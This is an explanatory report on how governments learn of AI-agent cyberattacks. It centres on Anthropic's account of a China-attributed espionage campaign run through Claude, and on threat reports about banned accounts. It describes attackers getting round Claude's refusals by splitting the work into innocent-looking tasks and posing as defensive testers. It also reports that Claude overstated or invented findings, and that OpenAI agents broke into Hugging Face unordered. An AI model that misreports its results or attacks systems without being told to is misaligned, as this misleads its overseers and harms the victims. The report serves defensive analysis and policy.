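# Government visibility into autonomous cyberattacks and who deploys them

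## What counts as an autonomous cyberattack and how one comes to light

An autonomous cyberattack is an intrusion into computer systems in which AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps. Companies have described such attacks since 2025. In late November 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of Switzerland, Italy and Britain warned of them within days of one another, and the British agency reported "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

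Governments learn of most autonomous cyberattacks from AI developers that notice misuse of their models, security firms, victims who come forward, or attackers who leave files exposed. Egan and Nie (2026), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. Any official estimate of the danger depends on visibility, which here means how much a government can know about which attacks used AI, how far the AI acted alone, and who ran it.

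### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions go through the same few stages, whoever carries them out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out four in *Common cyber attacks* (2016). The attacker first surveys the target, finding out which programs its servers run, which of them have known flaws and what its employees have let slip online. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets within reach of a weakness, for instance through an email attachment or a login page. In the breach, the attacker uses that weakness to gain access. In the last stage, which the NCSC calls "affect", the attacker explores the network, takes over more accounts (an administrator's, if possible), moves on to other machines and then carries out the aim of the attack, such as copying documents or shutting systems down. More capable attackers remove their traces as they leave.

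The weakness can be a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, but it is usually something more ordinary. The NCSC said in 2016 that attackers of all skill levels tend to try openly available tools first, and its November 2026 guidance on agent attacks lists login details left in published code, misconfigured systems and services with no password. Agents do the work within the existing stages of the sequence and have not added a new one. The NCSC sees the change in the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks.

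### Agents and degrees of autonomy

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when someone gives it tools and a goal and lets it take many steps without dictating each one. Agent frameworks, such as Hermes or OpenClaw, are the software that makes this possible. They connect the model to a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), a memory and other tools. The model writes a command, the framework runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command based on that result. The operator is the person or group that sets the task, and the developer is the company that trained the model.

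How much the operator still does varies a great deal. The security firm Sophos, in *A double-edged bleeding edge*, uses a "gradient of autonomy" that runs from a human driver with AI in the passenger seat to the reverse. A scale of four steps covers the known cases:

1. AI advises and people act. An Iranian state group known as TEMP.Zagros asked Google's model Gemini for help with writing malware while posing as a student with a final project, as Google's team for tracking hackers described in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025).
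2. AI acts and people approve the key steps. In a 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's model Claude did 80–90% of the work and humans stepped in at critical decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
3. AI runs unattended after one order. A system that Google named "exploit_agent" compares software before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update repaired, writes an attack on that flaw and launches it, as Otto reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).
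4. AI attacks although nobody ordered an attack. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The third step is recent. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* stated that nobody had yet reported an end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. It attributed this to models losing track of long sequences and failing to recover from simple errors. Nine months later, Google announced the exploit_agent case as the first of its kind. Even in that case, "no human in the loop" applies only to the intrusion. People built the system, and a configuration file included instructions for its user on where to enter the access keys for the language models. A single operation can also involve two steps, since, as Sophos points out, an operator may break in by hand and leave the rest to an agent.

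An attack is autonomous if the AI model picked the next step itself instead of following a list that someone had written in advance. Computer worms have spread without supervision for decades, so running unattended is not enough. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) distinguishes automation from autonomy and warns that people who mistake the first for the second withdraw their oversight too early, because an automated system fails in situations outside its programming.

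### Three questions in one headline

News of an "AI cyberattack" often mixes three questions: whether the attackers used AI, how much the AI did alone, and who ran the attack. Investigators answer them from different evidence, so in a single case one answer can be solid while another is close to a guess. Google's analysts could describe exploit_agent in detail because they had its code and a server holding data on its victims. Their evidence about who ran it was Russian-language comments in the code, and they named neither a group nor a state. Such comments are at best a clue to the developer's language, and anyone can write or copy them. The Swiss agency likewise confirmed five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful, but does not know who was behind any of them.

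Knowing only that an attacker used AI is less and less informative. "At this point, we can assume that all threat actors are using AI," John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's team, said in remarks that ITPro published in September 2026. Counts of AI incidents are less useful for the same reason. Sophos calls a figure such as "up 300%" meaningless if it combines a phishing email written by a chatbot with a coding agent that accidentally installed a tampered software package.

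The second question matters more for judging the danger, but investigators have had no standard way to record the answer. They describe intrusions with ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. According to Sophos, Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that the catalogue had no entries for the behaviour that set the most capable attackers apart, such as a model directing an attack across all its stages or changing course in real time. An investigator could therefore use ATT&CK correctly and still leave out how much the AI had done by itself.

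### Evidence of what AI could do

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* (Jan Wehner, 2026) sorts the available evidence into six sources. The first four mostly concern abilities and intentions and rarely establish anything about a particular attack.

Capability tests give the clearest numbers, but they don't show whether a criminal has used a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs models against "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which an attack takes dozens of steps. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts and finished a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. However, the networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them, so the tests did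 not measure whether they could break in. Developers, governments and testing organisations hold the results and may keep them private. Wehner adds that models master new tests almost as fast as people can build them.

The second source is defensive use, in which security firms and software makers use AI to find holes in their own systems. A model that does this well would help an attacker too, which is why many people were alarmed when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found hundreds of flaws in well-protected software. The companies that hold these findings also sell the products, and observers later argued about Anthropic's motives and how serious the flaws were. Defenders also work with permission, within a fixed scope, and often with nobody trying to stop them.

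The third source is open-source attack tools, which anyone can study. Developers publish most of them for legitimate security testing, and attackers then adopt them. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the firm TrendAI's analysis of activity against Japanese targets that used one such tool. Google saw another, PentAGI, in activity that targeted a US aerospace organisation and organisations in Asia. These tools indicate the minimum that attackers can do, since skilled groups probably have better private ones. The Swiss agency found that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October 2026, but the number of tools is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

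Criminal forums, the fourth source, show what attackers want and what they will pay for. Google's analysts follow English- and Russian-language forums and found in 2025 that almost every notable AI tool sold there was advertised as helping with phishing. Security firms and academic researchers do most of the monitoring. Much of what they read is uninformed talk or advertising for poor products, and the posts rarely concern a specific attack. One study that Wehner cites found that criminals were sceptical of AI, but it covered conversations from January to July 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. State hackers rarely appear on the forums.

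### Forensics and the LAMEHUG malware

Forensics means reconstructing an attack from the traces left on the victim's systems: malicious programs, activity logs, and the order and speed of commands. Of the six sources, it is the first that starts from a real intrusion. LAMEHUG, malware from the summer of 2025, shows how much investigators can learn from forensics under good conditions.

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government authorities (The Hacker News, 2025). The emails came from a hijacked account and appeared to be from ministry officials. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), published by the Ukrainian state agency to which CERT-UA belongs, says the attached program collected details about the machine, searched the user's folders for documents and sent both to the attackers.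 The program was new because it got the commands for these tasks from a language model instead of containing them. While running, it sent the model plain-English requests over the internet and executed whatever came back.

Investigators could read the requests to the model because they were carried inside the malware. Google's analysts identified the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which the program reached through Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "LameHug" Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* noted that the model comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. The use of an AI model is therefore firmly established, but the model clearly did little on its own, since the requests were fixed and the results went to the attackers rather than back to the model. Sophos classes the case as "AI-augmented", the middle of its gradient. CERT-UA linked the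 attack to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, with only moderate confidence.

Accounts differ on who found LAMEHUG. Wehner credits Google, while MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) and Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) credit the Ukrainians and date the discovery to July. CERT-UA, Ukraine's response team, published first, on 17 July 2025, with *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). Google's report followed on 5 November, but Google says it identified the malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, in June, so both accounts can be true. If Google's date is right, an American company spotted a Russian operation against Ukraine's government some weeks before CERT-UA received the reports that led it to the malware.

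Investigators seldom find an agent's instructions, because an agent that runs on the attacker's own machine need not leave them on the victim's. They must then infer its presence from behaviour, such as commands that arrive faster than a person could type, and an attacker can fake or hide those signs. Italy's response team warned in November 2026 that each action of an agent looks like normal traffic and that only the context reveals the agent, namely where requests come from, how often, and in what order. Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, expect agent attacks to become far harder to detect than conventional ones and propose remedies including decoy systems (honeypots). Google found, however, that for now the new automated tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

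The other limit is access to the traces, which belong to the victim and perhaps to a company it has hired. Many victims never look closely enough to learn whether AI was involved. Wehner cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. The Swiss cases became public partly because small and medium-sized companies chose to come forward. Investigators occasionally get much more than traces. The firm Gambit Security, for example, gained access to one attacker's private servers and found the instructions and project files for his AI coding tool.

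### Provider logs and what self-hosting removes

Finds like that depend on luck, but a company that runs a model on its own servers routinely has equivalent evidence in its provider logs, the records of what users ask and what the model answers. Forensic investigators have to infer intention from damage, while the logs show it in the operator's own words, along with every step the model took, the attempts that failed and the account behind them. The logs can help answer all three questions at once. The Iranian group that posed as a student pasted a script into Gemini that contained its control server's address and an encryption key, and Google used both to disrupt the group's campaign. Google can also compare such records with the findings of Mandiant, its incident-response unit, and so see the same attack from the attacker's side and the victim's, which few governments can do.

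Logs can also be misleading. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security company Irregular, describes the 2025 campaign as it looked to Anthropic, which saw thousands of small, plausible security tasks, none of them clearly malicious. Only the sequence of tasks revealed the operation. If an attacker spreads the work over several providers, each provider sees only part of that sequence. The companies also decide what to publish, and Wehner thinks they share their findings when it is in their interest.

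All of this assumes that the model runs on somebody else's servers, which an open-weight model need not do. Its developer releases the model's files, and anyone can download, run and alter them. When an operator self-hosts the model, on their own or rented machines, the developer has no record of the requests and cannot close an account or tighten the safeguards. The operator can also remove the safeguards. Billy Leonard of Google's team raised this concern with Axios in connection with LAMEHUG, although that malware used an open-weight model, Qwen, that was not self-hosted. Its requests went through Hugging Face, which could in principle have kept records, even if the stolen tokens would have pointed to the wrong people. Had the attackers run Qwen themselves, no such company would have handled the requests. Exploit_agent already combines leading commercial models with locally hosted ones,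 so no provider's logs can cover all of its work.

Wehner expects attackers to stop using models hosted on providers' servers if open-weight models come to match closed ones at the same price, if safeguards on closed models grow too strict to work around, or if most attacks turn out not to need the best models. The last condition may already hold for a good share of attacks, since someone who gets in through a missing password has little need for the strongest model.

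## A Chinese espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic discovered the best-known autonomous cyberattack through its own logs. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude write and run programs by itself, and traced this to an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic published its full account in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Nearly everything the public knows about the case comes from that report, a blog post of the same name and later remarks by two Anthropic employees.

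The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. *Anthropic Says China-Linked Hackers Used Claude to Run Largely Autonomous Cyber-Espionage*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the number at four and says the US government was not among the victims. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, told Congress in December 2025 that most of the attempts failed (hearing transcript: House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

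### Hours of AI work, minutes of review

The attackers first had to build a software framework to run the campaign. It split each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. It also tracked each attack's progress and connected Claude to open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, but the attackers got round this by giving it tasks that looked harmless in isolation and claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms carrying out defensive tests. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and took the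 most human labour.

Once the framework existed, an operator entered a target and Claude began. Anthropic divides what followed into six phases.

| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Almost none | Entered the targets and persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed services at several targets in parallel | General direction |
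| 3. Finding a way in | Looked for flaws, wrote attack code and tested it | Approved the move to a live attack |
| 4. Spreading through the network | Collected login details and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
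| 6. Documentation | Recorded every step in structured files | Could use the files to resume work or hand it over |

In one sequence the report describes, Claude found a flaw, wrote and tested an attack on it, broke in and looked around the internal network. This took Claude one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account records, created a hidden account for later access and wrote a summary of what it had taken. This took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

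If the shorter human times go with the shorter AI times, and the longer with the longer, people accounted for about 3–5% of the working time. Anthropic puts human effort at 10–20%, so its figure of 80–90% for the AI cannot be a simple share of working time. The company says it estimated the figure from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it does not explain the calculation. It also describes the figure in several ways. The report calls it a share of "tactical operations", the Anthropic blog post calls it a share of "the campaign", and Graham told Congress it was a share of the work that had previously required humans. A share of tactical work presumably excludes building the framework. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of how much of the hands-on hacking went through Claude, and it is a poor guide to how much the attack depended on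 people.

People made the riskiest decisions themselves. They decided whether to go from looking at a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen logins to move deeper into a network, and which data to take and keep. The Anthropic post estimates four to six such decisions in each hacking campaign. Some took only a few words. Klein told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks relayed by The Verge Today, that operators would write "Yes, continue" or "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" The second reply means that somebody was reading the output closely enough to doubt it.

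Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. Claude reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time that automation had saved, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, Albert Ziegler, head of AI at XBOW, a startup whose AI searches for security flaws, said that a model told to find a way into a system behaves like a dog told to fetch a ball. It wants to please, he said, so it will bring something back and insist that it is what was asked for.

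The same habit makes the logs harder to interpret. If Claude wrote that it had broken into a company, Anthropic had to confirm the break-in some other way. This may be why Anthropic refers to intrusions that it "validated".

Ziegler also said that an agent working for a long time eventually "breaks" and loses track of what it was doing. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the same weakness. GTG-1002's operators seem to have worked around it. Their framework stored the state of each attack outside the model, and Claude's notes let them resume a session days later without manually reconstructing its progress.

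The campaign was autonomous within each phase but not between phases, judged by whether the AI picked its own next step. Claude chose which stolen passwords to try on which systems, but Graham explained that it asked for approval before moving from reconnaissance to attack. It used only techniques that security specialists already knew. The attackers gained scale, and Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator with Claude could do the work of a team of ten.

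### From detection to publication

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, according to Graham's written testimony, so the attacks probably began around the start of September. The activity was first flagged by one of the company's automated systems, which include classifiers (models trained to recognise misuse) and YARA rules (a common format for describing suspicious patterns). People then took over the investigation, using Claude to help analyse the data. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It published its findings on 13 November, about eight weeks after detecting the campaign.

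Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them but did not remove anyone from victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams for longer operations after the first round of spying. Only the victims could close off that access, so warning them was at least as important as banning the accounts. Anthropic has not published how many organisations it warned or when.

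The report is just as vague about governments, referring to "relevant authorities" without naming an agency or a country. The public record therefore shows little more than that some authority knew of the campaign by about the end of September 2025.

On 2 December, US Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates the country's cyber policy. They asked when Anthropic had told his office or one of the agencies it works with, which agencies had joined the investigation, whether the group had targeted American agencies or contractors, and whether the office knew of other attacks by autonomous agents. They requested answers by 9 January 2026. The office did not immediately respond to questions from Cybersecurity Dive, and it does not appear to have published a reply since. Hassan was a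 senior member of the Senate's homeland security committee and Ernst sat on the Armed Services Committee's cyber subcommittee, so they were better placed than most of Congress to have heard already.

It is also not public when the Department of Homeland Security or its cybersecurity agency, CISA, learned of the campaign. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic on 26 November. Its letter uses only information from the published report and press coverage, though its members may have had private briefings. Foreign governments whose agencies were targets may have heard from Anthropic as "affected entities", from their allies, or not at all.

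The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its blog post's claim that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The post now says that the AI made thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". This cut the claimed speed by a factor of hundreds, if not more. The only other edit the company listed was an extra link to the report, and the figures for targets, intrusions and the AI's share of the work did not change. The old figure remained in press coverage such as Firstpost's, which said that Claude could perform thousands of actions per second.

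Anthropic argues in its report that the speed of the requests "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". At several requests per second, nobody was typing them, but a framework working through a fixed list could send requests just as fast, so the speed doesn't show that Claude chose the steps. Claude's use of the results it got back, such as working out which logins opened which systems, is better evidence of autonomy, though the public has only Anthropic's summary of it.

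### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers complained about this within a day. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out on LinkedIn that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as addresses and file fingerprints, that let other defenders search their systems for the same attacker. He added that the techniques were all standard and that existing tools already detect them. Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but did not want to release them to the general public.

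That answers the complaint about defence better than the one about proof. Companies that received the information could look for the attackers, but everyone else still had to take the account on trust. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, where the model had hallucinated, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. Anthropic's estimate that people made four to six decisions per campaign partly answers the third question. It has published no prompts, code samples or error rates that would settle the others.

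Even less public evidence supported the attribution to China. The report gives no grounds for it, and these came out only piecemeal. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers and that the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was further evidence he could not disclose. Graham added in his testimony that the network the attackers used to hide their location had provided technical evidence, and that they took breaks at lunchtime in China.

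Activity during Chinese office hours is weak evidence, because it fits anyone who works those hours and a careful impostor could imitate it. The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but outsiders cannot judge it without the details. China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said on 14 November that he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). China could be expected to deny the accusation whether or not it was true. The MITRE ATT&CK entry on the campaign is worded slightly more cautiously than Anthropic's report, describing a "likely China nexus". But the techniques it lists all cite a single reference and follow Anthropic's account, so the entry does not independently confirm the attribution.

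Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of model odd. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model at home, whereas an American company with a large security team was likely to notice the activity. She suggested that the hackers wanted the attention and were sending Washington a message. This is possible, but it doesn't fit well with their efforts to hide, which included a concealed network and many separate accounts. Graham gave Congress a simpler explanation, that they used an American model because it was the best available.

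Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Semafor argued that a disclosure like this also serves as advertising, since hackers had preferred Claude to Chinese models such as DeepSeek. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people who want "regulatory capture" of frightening the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had itself released open models, so both sides had interests at stake. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make the account false. Anthropic's report also includes details that would not appear in a pure advertisement, such as the invented passwords and the success of the attackers' simple cover story.

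The argument over the word "autonomous" was partly about how much people read into it. Anthropic's report describes an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, told The Star that the campaign was not fully automated and that "human orchestration still anchors key elements". Klein told CyberScoop that the campaign was the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Some coverage was less careful. The CyberScoop article opened by saying that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, when 30 was the number of targets.

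The main technical claims are plausible even without Anthropic's data. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework around a public version of ChatGPT and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The attackers' identity is the hardest part for outsiders to check.

Anthropic notes twice in its report that it can see only how people use Claude, and both times adds that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". That may be right, but logs from one company cannot show it, and they cannot show whether GTG-1002 was using a second model elsewhere at the same time. Graham testified that Anthropic passed its indicators to other leading AI developers, but he did not say whether any of them had found the same group. Anthropic has since published further reports on misuse, including *Countering misuse of AI*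 in September 2026.

### The House hearing of December 2025

In a letter of 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify on 17 December, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) first reported. The committee wrote that the case showed what a well-resourced state group could do with commercial American AI "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". In the end, Graham appeared for Anthropic, alongside Royal Hansen, who runs security engineering at Google, and two witnesses from smaller firms. Only part of the hearing dealt with the attack, because the two subcommittees holding it also had quantum computing and cloud services on the agenda.

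Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham answered that the attackers had put considerable resources into evading the safeguards. They had hidden where their traffic came from, divided the attack into parts that looked innocent and passed the work off to the model as ethical. Magaziner thought that a request to look for weaknesses should set off "an instant flag". But security staff make the same request every day to protect their own systems, and Graham called this one of the key issues in cybersecurity. Anthropic officials had earlier told CyberScoop that they identify malicious activity mostly by monitoring what users do, rather than through guardrails inside the model.

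Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether software or a person had found the attack. Graham said an automated alarm had led to a human investigation. Luttrell then asked what would happen when attacks no longer involved people but defenders still needed them. Graham said he was optimistic about using AI for the task, and Hansen added that Google had been running automated defences without humans behind Gmail and its Chrome browser for almost a decade. Neither answer fully addressed his concern, because the alarm in this case had also been automated, and Anthropic had still needed ten days of investigation to establish the full extent of the operation.

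Members learned very little about what the government knew. Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked what visibility the Department of Homeland Security and CISA have when attackers misuse AI tools. Graham said he was "not familiar with the specific visibility". Josh Brecheen, who chaired the oversight subcommittee, asked which part of the department Anthropic worked with, so that he could thank its staff. Graham did not name one and offered to follow up. When Troy Carter of Louisiana asked whether companies and government were sharing threat information fast enough, Graham said that it should "always happen faster and more". The questioning never established when a US agency had first heard of GTG-1002.

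Members also left open whether the United States had been a target. Magaziner called the campaign the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", and Andy Ogles, who chaired the cybersecurity subcommittee, described it as an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Michael Coates, another witness, wrote that it had hit several targets across the country. Graham wrote in his statement, the only one based on Anthropic's own records, that the roughly 30 targeted systems belonged to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well be American, but he did not say so, and nobody asked him to reconcile the accounts.

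Graham asked Congress to give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department that tests new models under voluntary agreements. He also wanted stronger channels for AI developers and the government to exchange signs of misuse, as companies in critical infrastructure already do, and he asked officials to identify the systems that most need protection. Hansen focused on defenders, who he said outnumber attackers but have to start using AI to find and repair flaws. He also said organisations should replace the outdated software that contains most of the weaknesses. He repeated Anthropic's account of the attack and offered no evidence from Google to confirm or contradict it.

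Both men asked for help with voluntary cooperation. Graham did not propose a duty to report an attack by a deadline. When Magaziner asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards, Hansen pointed to a security framework Google had published. Hansen also supported renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share threat data and was due to expire at the end of January 2026.

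Graham made his most direct argument about visibility when he called for restricting China's access to advanced AI chips. He wrote that Anthropic could detect the hackers, stop them and inform the US government because they had to use an American model. If Chinese models became as capable, he wrote, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." Anthropic has a commercial interest in such restrictions because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. His point about visibility is still sound, and it applies to any self-hosted model, including American ones.

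In a written answer to Representative James Walkinshaw after the hearing, Graham again urged Congress to establish "formal channels" for AI developers and the government to share intelligence. Anthropic had warned the authorities in September 2025, but Graham evidently did not think whatever route it had used was enough.

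## What AI companies' threat reports show and leave out

Much of what the public knows about hackers' use of AI models comes from threat reports, in which a company describes attackers it has observed or banned. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 was one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published others, and each company decides which cases to include.

### From a flagged account to a published case

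A case often starts when software flags an account. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic finds malicious accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Sometimes the lead comes from outside the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company uncovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project.

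Some cases probably never reach a threat report, because the requests look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this the "gray zone" and gives translating texts, modifying code and creating a website as examples. After ChatGPT refused to write malicious programs for one Russian-speaking malware developer, the developer asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI says this is why it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour.

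Investigators also need records to examine. Anthropic now requires that requests to its Fable model be kept for 30 days to help it detect misuse, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's article *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic previously kept some customers' requests for less time, or not at all.

Investigators must next work out which accounts belong together. OpenAI tied a cluster of Chinese-language accounts to known hacking groups partly because one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Attackers can make accounts harder to link by dividing work among them. In a Korean-language cluster, each account stuck to one narrow task, such as setting up a private network or converting a browser extension, so each would have looked much like an ordinary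 programmer's. If investigators miss the links, one large operation looks like several small ones or goes unnoticed.

When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the provider's logs show the activity under the victim's name. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model and identifies the account to bill, so the attacker also gets free computing power. Anthropic describes criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and an activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic eventually detected both, but it cannot count the cases it missed.

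Once the investigators are confident, the company bans the accounts and shares technical indicators with other firms. Anthropic also informs authorities "where appropriate", so governments may know of cases that the public does not. Publication comes last and is the most selective step. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. Publication can also be slow. The same report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted as far back as December 2025.

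After an AI company bans a user or its model refuses a request, the company usually loses sight of the operation, which may still continue. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an example that did not involve hacking. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI saw evidence that the campaign had gone ahead without its model only because the user also had ChatGPT edit internal status reports.

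### The study of 832 banned accounts

The closest thing to a statistical survey is Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company published the full analysis by Guru and colleagues on 3 June 2026, with a shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The telecoms company Verizon also included some of the results in an annual report on data breaches.

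The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for hacking that year. The researchers kept the accounts for which they had enough detail, summarized what each user had done, and matched the actions in each summary to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's "tactics", which are an attacker's broad aims, such as getting in, hiding or stealing data.

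Most users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to write malware, and almost as many (64.7%) used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Measured by observations rather than accounts, lateral movement made up 0.7% of the total.

These are shares of a selected group of banned accounts, not of attacks. A user who wrote malware with Claude may never have used it on anyone. Guru and colleagues take the low figure for lateral movement as a sign that attackers use AI less once they are inside a network. But Anthropic may have banned many of them before they got that far, or they may have done the later work with another model.

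In the study, the share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic scored every account from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model could help with the harm requested, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that part of that rise may come from Anthropic getting better at spotting serious attackers. The score also depends heavily on Anthropic's own tools. Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts, and the company's safety classifiers contributed to the damage score. When the researchers removed the skill grade, the ranking of the accounts barely changed (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96). This suggests that the skill grade was not driving the results, but it does not test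 the score against what happened to victims.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but their evidence is a change in shares within a selected group, and a share can rise while the number falls.

The study offers more convincing evidence that the number of techniques an account used does not predict how dangerous it was. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, the most serious case, with the maximum score of 100, used 30, and several low-risk accounts used more. The framework that ran its attacks set GTG-1002 apart. An official who ranked attackers by the number of techniques they used would have placed those low-risk accounts above it.

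### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September report describes a few operations in much more detail. It covers seven kinds of misuse, including propaganda and fraud. The table lists its main hacking cases.

| Operators | What AI did | What people did | What succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Rebuilt malware when security products detected it, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | Chose the targets and refined the AI's instructions | Took email from at least eight organisations, the software kit for a drone vision system and over 300,000 identity records |
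| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | In one theft, nearly all the work of taking 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours | Set broad goals and demanded ransoms | Took data on about 200 customers of one software company and over a terabyte from another firm |
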